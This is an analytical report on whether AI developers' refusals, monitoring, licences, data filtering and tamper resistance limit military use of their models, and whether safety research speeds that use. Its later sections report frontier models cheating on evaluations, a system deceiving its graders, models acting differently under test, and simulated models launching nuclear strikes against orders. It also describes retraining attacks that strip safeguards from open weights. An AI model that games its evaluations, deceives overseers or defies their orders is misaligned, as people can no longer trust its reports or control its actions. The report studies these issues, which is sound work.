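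OpenAI says the document containing the phrase was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The government's lawyer first confirmed that The Intercept had the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days later that the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. The update OpenAI signed on 27 February for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text.

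The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the government. The documents are strong evidence that someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, but they don't show that OpenAI promised one. "Minimal" could mean anything from fewer mistaken refusals to almost no safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably means "little or no safeguards".

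A military buyer can also test a model for unwanted refusals before accepting it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version of Claude before it goes into service, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. If officials find a refusal they dislike, they can ask for a change or choose another supplier.

In the United States, refusals can now count against the supplier in court, as they did when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation. Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not help it, because the Pentagon will need new versions of the model and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's explanation that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Refusals that effectively stop government use may therefore help the government justify excluding the supplier, after which the work moves to another model.

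Even so, a trained refusal does have one advantage on a classified network, because it works when nobody from the developer is watching.

### Finding a hundred accounts among ten million

On a public service, monitoring usually starts with a classifier, an automatic system that scores requests or whole conversations for signs of forbidden use. The commercial Claude's safeguards do this in real time and can sometimes intervene. Developers can also use a model to remove names from conversations, group similar ones and describe each group. Analysts then read a description such as "adapting flight software to carry explosives" instead of private messages, and may notice a kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect. Human investigators examine the most suspicious accounts, look for connections between them such as shared payment details, and decide which to ban.

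The main difficulty is that forbidden military users are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts and that 100 of them belong to such users. A classifier that catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a forbidden military user.

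| Invented case | Military users flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The classifier misses nobody | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| A second check catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

If the developer bans every flagged account in the starting case, it shuts out 10,000 innocent customers to stop 90 soldiers. If investigators instead spend an hour on each flag, five or six of them would need about a year. Reducing false alarms improves these results a great deal, while a perfect catch rate barely changes them. The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both may wrongly flag a military historian or a student of drone engineering. The ten soldiers the classifier misses in the starting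 case are likely to include the most careful ones.

A good tip can help more than a better classifier. Suppose a government agency or a journalist gives the developer a tip that narrows the search to 10,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to military users. The original classifier then flags 45 of the 50 military accounts and only about 10 innocent ones, so more than 80% of its flags are correct. An assessor should ask where a developer's tips come from as well as how accurate its classifier is.

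### What monitoring has caught

In the clearest early case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and, after investigating, said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets worldwide, including large technology companies (Fortune, 2025). Claude's refusals had already failed when monitoring exposed the campaign.

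Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes, for the first time, people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones, and for the systems that aim and control them. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports such work in China, Russia and Yemen, along with intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes.

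In another case, an account linked to Iran used Claude and public data to develop what Anthropic calls "targeting recommendations against US naval forces". Anthropic banned the account, built new detection methods and told the authorities, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The ban prevents further work with Claude, but the user had already made "targeting handbooks" and a program for tracking ships. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether Iran used the results in an operation.

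Misuse can be detected before a system is in operation. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was still building a commercial system for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The same article describes Chinese government users who had Claude judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and choose people for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. This state misuse looks more like policing than military work. An assessor who counts every state-linked case as military diversion will overestimate how much military diversion monitoring catches.

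Few figures show the scale of forbidden use. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Those accounts include ones run by ordinary criminals, and they are far fewer than the more than 20,000 false accounts that a single reseller once ran at once, any of which could have served a military customer.

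All of these cases come from Anthropic's own reports. They are good evidence that foreign state users reach its public service and that it catches some of them, which is a real benefit for someone worried about adversaries. The size of that benefit is unknown because the cases don't show what share of attempts monitoring stops. They also provide almost no evidence about the armed forces of the developer's own country, which mostly use the models outside the public service and with permission.

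### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military in 2025 is a rare public example of a company finding a forbidden military use and then switching services off. The dispute mainly concerned cloud storage, but Microsoft faced the same problem as a company that hosts an AI model, because it sold a general service and had promised not to read what its customer stored there.

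According to Lawfare, Microsoft said in May 2025, after public criticism and a first review, that "based on everything we currently know" it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, had been storing enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants, and said that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use.

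Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in September that the reviewers had worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the customer's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company could see roughly how much its customer stored and where, but it learned from journalists what the files probably contained.

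On 25 September Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote that the company had reviewed the decision with the ministry, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the calls out of the Netherlands. It did so within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions.

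An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, SecurityWeek reports. The official had a reason to play down the loss, but the claim is consistent with the reported move. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from shifting the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

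If the reports are right, the use had gone on for about three years before a tip exposed it, and the customer had seven weeks to prepare for the cut-off. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which mattered to the employees who had protested against it, but there is no sign that the surveillance itself decreased. To reduce a use, and not only its own involvement, a company would have to act before the customer can move elsewhere, and other suppliers would have to refuse the same work.

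### Behind an integrator or on a classified network

Developers often see less than Microsoft did. When an integrator builds a model into its own product, hundreds of analysts may send requests through one account, and the integrator's software may rewrite their questions before the model receives them. The developer might see only a request to rank twelve locations by several criteria, while the integrator and the customer know what the locations are and who will act on the answer.

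On a classified network, the developer may be unable to see how its model is used, as with the Claude models that the Pentagon deployed. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but according to the California court, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The organisation whose use is in question may therefore hold the information needed to look for forbidden use.

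On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International reported that at least 120 children died. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven system, which draws on Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

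In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei what part Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He added that Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei did say "I think", and he may have been relying on the Pentagon's stated practice. But the objection is right about the evidence, because Anthropic had no record of its own to show whether the military had respected this principle, one of the company's two limits.

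Access to the prompts might not have settled the question either. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That pace alone does not prove that officers approved strikes carelessly, since they may have prepared many of the targets before the war and several teams could have reviewed them at once. But a record of human approval would not rule it out. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". To test this, an investigator would need to know what each officer saw, how long they spent on it and how often officers rejected a proposed target. Most of that information is in the military's own systems rather than the model's logs.

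### Proposals for seeing more

One proposal is to put company staff inside the secure environment, as OpenAI says it does with its cleared employees. OpenAI's models also run only in the cloud, so no copies run aboard a drone or another weapon, where the company could not observe or update them. If OpenAI's safety systems do run on the classified network, the company may be able to block some requests there, which Anthropic could not do.

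How much the staff can do is less clear. Secrecy law would probably stop an engineer who saw a forbidden use from telling the public, and perhaps from telling most of the company's managers. The engineers may also be there mainly to make the model useful, as Anthropic's reportedly are at the NSA. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all" in OpenAI's published contract terms. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that gets some of its money from Anthropic. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing what its staff may inspect, whom they may tell and whether they can stop a task.

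Another option is to leave the records with the customer but make them hard to falsify. Each log entry can include a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry creates a mismatch. If the army regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body, that body can later detect a change without reading the secret contents. This would have suited the Minab case, where the question arose after the event. But it would not stop a forbidden use in progress, and it would miss any work a unit did on a system without logging.

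Somebody also has to read the logs, and an auditor who samples them at random is unlikely to find a rare breach. If one request in 100,000 is forbidden, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one, and the auditor would have to read about 300,000 to raise the chance to 95%. With risk scores like those Claude Gov already records, the auditor could start with the most suspicious requests. The auditor would still miss some breaches, because mass surveillance can consist of thousands of requests that each look routine. To detect it, the auditor would need to examine which databases the model was connected to and how many people's records the model processed.

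The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. A law firm hired by the company can examine the company's records, as at Microsoft, but it has no right to enter a military network. The Pentagon's inspector general or cleared staff from a congressional committee could get much fuller access. Using them would also answer Khlaaf's objection that private companies should not make decisions in war that belong to states. But these officials would normally check whether the military had obeyed the law. Under an any-lawful-use clause, they could find a use that the developer never wanted and have no breach to report.

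## Judging safeguards on models that anyone can download

If a hosted model refuses a soldier's request, or the developer closes the soldier's account, the soldier can run an open-weight model on the army's own machines. Nobody outside the army then sees the requests. Any restraint has to come from the licence or from safeguards the developer built into the weights before publishing them.

### What a developer gives up

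In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and points out that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

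A developer can publish a corrected model, but each user decides whether to install it. The developer can also publish the filters that check requests and answers on its hosted service, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

The developer also can no longer monitor its users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, suggests looking for indirect signs of misuse, such as altered copies on public sites or patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. An army that keeps its altered copy on a closed network would leave neither of these signs.

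The developer controls when it releases the weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights last. This order gives the developer a chance to find and fix problems before it publishes the weights and loses control of the model.

### Licences and the Llama case

Meta published its Llama models under terms that forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But in June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Llama. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported this for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

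The team had built ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Cheung (2024) reports in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that, in the team's tests, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on two scores that compare an answer's wording with a reference text. ChatBIT also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna got it wrong. These results are modest, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

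Other Chinese work on Llama was also at the research stage. Cheung describes a simulation by researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the scores for jamming strategy by 25–31%, but that gain may not carry over to real aircraft and radar.

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling their 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) that developers use to train most such models. But a developer needs trillions of tokens to train a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that, so the Chinese team only had to adapt the model for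 military use.

Meta could do little about the breach, and Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". To enforce the licence, Meta would have had to learn of the use, identify the people responsible and find a court with power over them. Reporters could trace ChatBIT because its makers had written a paper about it, and a unit that published nothing would probably have escaped notice. Both reports call the base model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so it is unclear which licence applied. People who modify a model and upload it again also do not reliably keep the original terms, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

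The ban was probably a bigger obstacle to organisations that respect contracts. In November 2024, the month Reuters published its story, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Oracle was using it to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. The article also cites a Bloomberg report of similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Scale AI built Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses (*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*). In 2025, Meta extended the offer to more allies and described its work with the arms company Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers (*Strengthening US National Security by Making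 Llama Available to Key Allies*).

The PLA researchers' use of Llama was diversion, but the American use was not, because Meta had permitted it. Someone worried about adversaries would object only to the PLA researchers' use. An opponent of all military use would see that the licence failed to prevent one army from using Llama and later allowed several others to use it.

### What the PLA asks for and what it uses

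The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be only one in 45,000, but that share is a poor measure of how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, because a unit can download the model without buying anything and one purchase can serve many users.

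Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story.

McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range (a practice network) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A further request concerned "psychological attack" and propaganda. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is experimenting with language models across many tasks, but they acknowledge that the documents aren't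 enough to support comprehensive claims about adoption. In April 2026 they said a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases was forthcoming.

Some requests have led to contracts, mostly with private companies, which shows that some units have committed money. Jamestown reports that some trials have also begun, so some units have something to test. In one case of actual use, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that his team was using DeepSeek. The team designs aircraft, so his statement doesn't show that the model is used in a cockpit. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) estimates that the PLA "has likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work, but this purchase is not confirmed.

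Neither Jamestown nor McFaul and Bresnick identify a DeepSeek-based system in regular service with combat units. Secrecy could explain this, as could doubts among the PLA's own experts. According to Jamestown, specialists at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. They find another version more suitable, but it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes have reported varying response times, results that are hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Other analysts worry about data leaks and enemies manipulating a model whose workings are public.

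DeepSeek also has influential supporters. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology value that it can run on less advanced Chinese chips, and think it could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare. Supporters have some incentive to praise a model that Chinese officials celebrate as a national achievement, so the doubts are stronger evidence. Jamestown called adoption "nascent" in October 2025. Newer models may have fixed some of the reported problems since then.

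### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Users can ignore a licence, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out material related to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

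They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either the filtered data or all of it. They tested these models with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons, which they first had to repair because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. On the stricter questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and on one version they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

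The filtered models also withstood later retraining of up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models with the best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

Later experiments have improved on these results, though they used smaller models and filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering words and phrases became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging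 for its use on much larger ones.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined data filtering with repeated adjustments during training that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

Filtering training data has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss, and note that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them. Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, the models did well.

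### Making a model resist retraining

Another approach is to accept that the model has learned something dangerous and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR. During training it simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. They hoped a real attacker would then have to do so much retraining that starting from the published model would hardly be worthwhile.

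TAR did not live up to this hope. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such defences often report that they survive thousands of steps of retraining, but even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, tested 21 open-weight models, including five specially hardened ones, and none kept its safeguards against every attack. The testers had full access to the weights, as an army would after downloading a model.

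### Why ordinary skills are hard to remove

Both approaches have had some success with biology and medicine, but most military work is different. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Filtering seems to do little against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Most military uses, including the tasks in the PLA's requests, depend on skills such as translating, summarising, programming and planning, rather than on precise knowledge or general tendencies. A model learns these skills from a large part of its data, and civilian customers want them.

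| Task in a PLA request | Civilian work that needs the same skill | Separate material to filter out |
|---|---|---|
| Translate documents and extract key facts | Business translation, legal research | None |
| Analyse flight paths and compare images | Air traffic control, mapping | Very little |
| Command a group of unmanned vehicles | Warehouse robots, search and rescue | Some writing on tactics |
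| Attack a practice network | Testing a company's security | Some attack methods, which defenders also study |
| Produce propaganda | Advertising, election campaigns | Very little |

Cyber operations are the hardest case to judge. They involve specialised knowledge, and an attack tool can do serious harm. But Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of closely intertwined skills, and regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

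A developer might be able to remove military knowledge as a whole, as Rathi and Radford removed medicine. This might mean removing field manuals, weapons engineering and writing on tactics, which would make the model less useful to historians, journalists and arms-control experts. The Llama case suggests that this would not hold an army back for long. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers complained that Llama's general training data contained too little about military matters. In their view, the model already had the gap that a filter would create, and the ChatBIT team worked to fill it with its own records. Armies have manuals, reports and recordings that no public model has been trained on.

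Military analysts also routinely supply the information they want a model to work on. An officer who wants a summary of forty intercepted messages pastes them in. The biology experiment showed that a filtered model handles information well when the user supplies it. Researchers worry about this weakness in biology, and military analysts would exploit it just by working as they normally do.

Tamper resistance is also limited to preserving the refusals a developer chose to train. Without any tampering, DeepSeek R1 answered about three-quarters of the sensitive questions in EdgeRunner's military test. A Chinese developer is unlikely to train a model to refuse the PLA, and Meta has invited the US military to use Llama.

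A safeguard based on who is running the model would suit the problem better than one based on the subject. Casper and colleagues discuss tying a model to approved hardware, or encrypting it so that users need the developer's help to run it. Neither method is ready, and encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while even ChatBIT had 13 billion. A model that people can run only with the developer's approval would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

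Filtering could still matter for a few military uses that depend on a small body of specialised knowledge, mainly biological and chemical weapons. Someone who wants to prevent those uses in particular has good reason to support filtering.

### Who needs somebody else's model

A safeguard on one developer's weights can reduce military use only if the user has no equally good alternative. China clearly has alternatives, since the PLA's requests for DeepSeek show that it can use domestic models, and its preference for Chinese technology gives it a reason to use them even when a foreign model is better. A Meta spokesperson reportedly made a similar point to Reuters in 2024, calling one outdated American model insignificant compared with China's spending on AI (*Meta expands Llama AI access to U.S. government and defense partners*). Meta had an interest in playing down the problem, but later events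 support its argument.

If Meta had never published Llama, the ChatBIT team would have had to build on another model, but the direct delay would probably have been short. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months after the ChatBIT paper, and a less capable Chinese model might have been good enough sooner. The indirect effect is harder to estimate, because Chinese developers can also learn from published American weights, as they can from distillation, to build better models for the PLA.

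A small state or an armed group, by contrast, can't afford to train a leading model, so it depends on downloads, accounts opened under false names, or a friendly supplier. Anthropic's report on misuse in 2026 included weapons work in Yemen, which shows that there is demand for AI help in places without a large AI industry.

Running the largest open-weight models takes powerful computers and skilled staff, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that most of the risk from them will come from well-resourced users. But it warns that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for less skilled people to use. A small force may not need the largest model, since one that runs on a single machine might translate messages or draft propaganda well enough.

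Undoing a filter is also a greater expense for some users than for others. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be assembling good material for retraining, and report that the documents and test questions for their own experiment cost over $200,000 to make. That is only slightly more than the PLA's average AI contract with a private vendor, about $170,000. For a small armed group it could be a serious expense, and willing experts might be harder to find than the money. Dangerous material would probably cost more than the harmless substitute used in the experiment. But the group could avoid the expense by downloading an equally good model whose developer had not filtered its training data.

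## Judging the research itself: whether safety work restrains military use or makes it easier

Developers use access rules, contracts, refusals and data filters to keep armed forces from using some of their models' capabilities. Much safety research aims instead to make models follow instructions, withstand attacks and behave predictably, which are qualities armed forces also want. The same research could therefore help a developer block some military uses while making its models more attractive for others.

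| Research | How it could reduce military use | How it could increase military use |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: training models to pursue the goals people intend | Models refuse forbidden tasks more consistently | Commanders trust models that follow orders |
| Robustness: keeping a model working under attack | Users struggle to trick a model out of its refusals | Enemies struggle to fool a military system |
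| Interpretability: explaining a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings | Investigators find out what a model did, or show that it is unfit for combat | Officials can audit a model and approve it sooner |
| Dangerous-capability testing: measuring whether a model could help cause serious harm | Developers restrict the models that could do most damage | Armies learn which models are worth having |
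| Verification: checking that states keep their promises about AI | Rivals can agree on limits | Uses within the limits become easier to defend |

### Armed forces are asking for this research

One argument is that safety research speeds up military adoption of AI, because armed forces adopt systems they can rely on and alignment makes AI systems reliable and obedient. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think-tank paper, argues that until recently models were not capable enough for much national security work, and that trust will become the main obstacle as they improve. An agency that trusted a model could give it access to more intelligence, connect it to command systems, or let it run cyber operations on the open internet.

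The US government already acts on this view. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to prioritize research on these qualities. The order uses "steerability" to mean the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Many alignment researchers would describe their own work in much the same way.

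That month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited university teams to work on interpretability, control and robustness. The guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), draws partly on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The problems it describes come from the alignment literature: models that learn the wrong goal in training, agents that may work against their operators, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. DARPA wants officials to be able to deploy AI "with justified confidence", and it believes companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. If so, academics who work on them will give the armed forces something they could not easily buy from companies.

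Some people in the alignment field welcome this. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". Another post, *AICRAFT*, advertised a DARPA-funded project in which engineers from the company AE Studio would test six researchers' ideas for two weeks each. One commenter likened it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. A supporter answered that the Pentagon will build AI systems anyway, and that these will be less well aligned if the best researchers stay away. AE Studio's side also said that the money pays for basic science, as a National Science Foundation grant would.

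The two sides are partly answering different questions. If alignment researchers abstain, the Pentagon may use just as much AI and have more accidents. If they take part, it may have fewer accidents but use AI for more tasks. Someone who mainly fears accidents should therefore want researchers to take part, and someone who opposes military use in general should not.

These programmes are strong evidence that armed forces want safety research, but they don't show that the research has sped up any deployment. AI Forge was still looking for teams in June, and six two-week trials are too small to have had much effect.

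### Armies that don't wait

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 2026 is the best evidence against the idea that armed forces adopt only what they can rely on. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that the Pentagon "must accept" the risks of imperfect alignment. In the same paragraph, he orders his AI office to measure how quickly its main projects deploy their systems and to report the results monthly. The memorandum also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

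Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by "reliability or performance". That slightly overstates the case, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, though he did not ask for a measure of reliability.

The Pentagon's conduct in the war with Iran fits the memorandum. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, and Maven sped up the targeting. Maven has relied mainly on vision models, but the frontier language models it recently added were far from fully aligned. In July, CNAS (2026) reported that on the hardest tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, at least one in six of the frontier models' apparent successes involved cheating. AISI found that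 every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to.

Armies have long kept using weapons that failed. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS cites these accidents to explain why the armed forces have spent so much on testing. The US Army kept the Patriot and paid to make it more reliable.

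Reliability probably matters more when nobody checks the machine's work and the result can't be undone, as with a missile launch, than when an analyst can correct a bad summary. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can soon build AI into physical autonomous systems on the scale that enthusiasts imagine. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats winning service members' trust in AI as a separate problem from acquiring the technology. Alignment research may therefore have little effect on how many soldiers use AI, since they are already adopting it, but a much larger effect on how many decisions they hand over to it.

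This creates a problem for people whose only aim is to prevent fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons partly because Claude was not reliable enough. If alignment research succeeds, that reason disappears. A limit will last longer if it rests on a reason that research can't remove, such as the belief that a person should answer for every killing.

### Obedient to whom?

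There is good historical evidence that alignment makes models more useful. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* points out that major developers train their models on human feedback because models without it could not compete. AE Studio sells alignment research, but its example is sound. Training on human feedback helped turn erratic text generators into products that armies and other customers wanted to buy.

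Training that rewards a model for completing tasks can also teach it to cheat. CNAS describes a robotic arm that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people grading it thought it had succeeded. CNAS explains that this kind of failure is worse than ordinary error because an army can improve a system that aims badly by making it more capable, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, more capability will help it hit more of them. Alignment research that solved this problem would be very useful to an army.

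However, an aligned model may still disobey. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while soldiers must sometimes keep secrets, deceive an enemy and use force. CNAS concludes that the usual methods may not transfer well to military work. In the dispute over Claude, for example, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic partly because of the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models. The same methods could produce a model that refuses to choose targets or one that hardly refuses anything. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values", without specifying whose.

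Trump's June order requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or make material changes without the government's approval. When the White House asks for research on controllable AI, it means AI that the chain of command controls. A developer can still train its public model to refuse requests from foreign soldiers. But better training methods won't let the developer impose its own limits on the US military if the military decides how the model should behave.

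A perfectly obedient model would also remove a safeguard that people sometimes provide by disobeying. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure and correctly declared a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether a military AI system would leave room for that kind of disobedience. They also cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Making models more obedient would help prevent such strikes, but it would not help if the order itself were mistaken.

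### Whether reliable weapons kill fewer people by mistake

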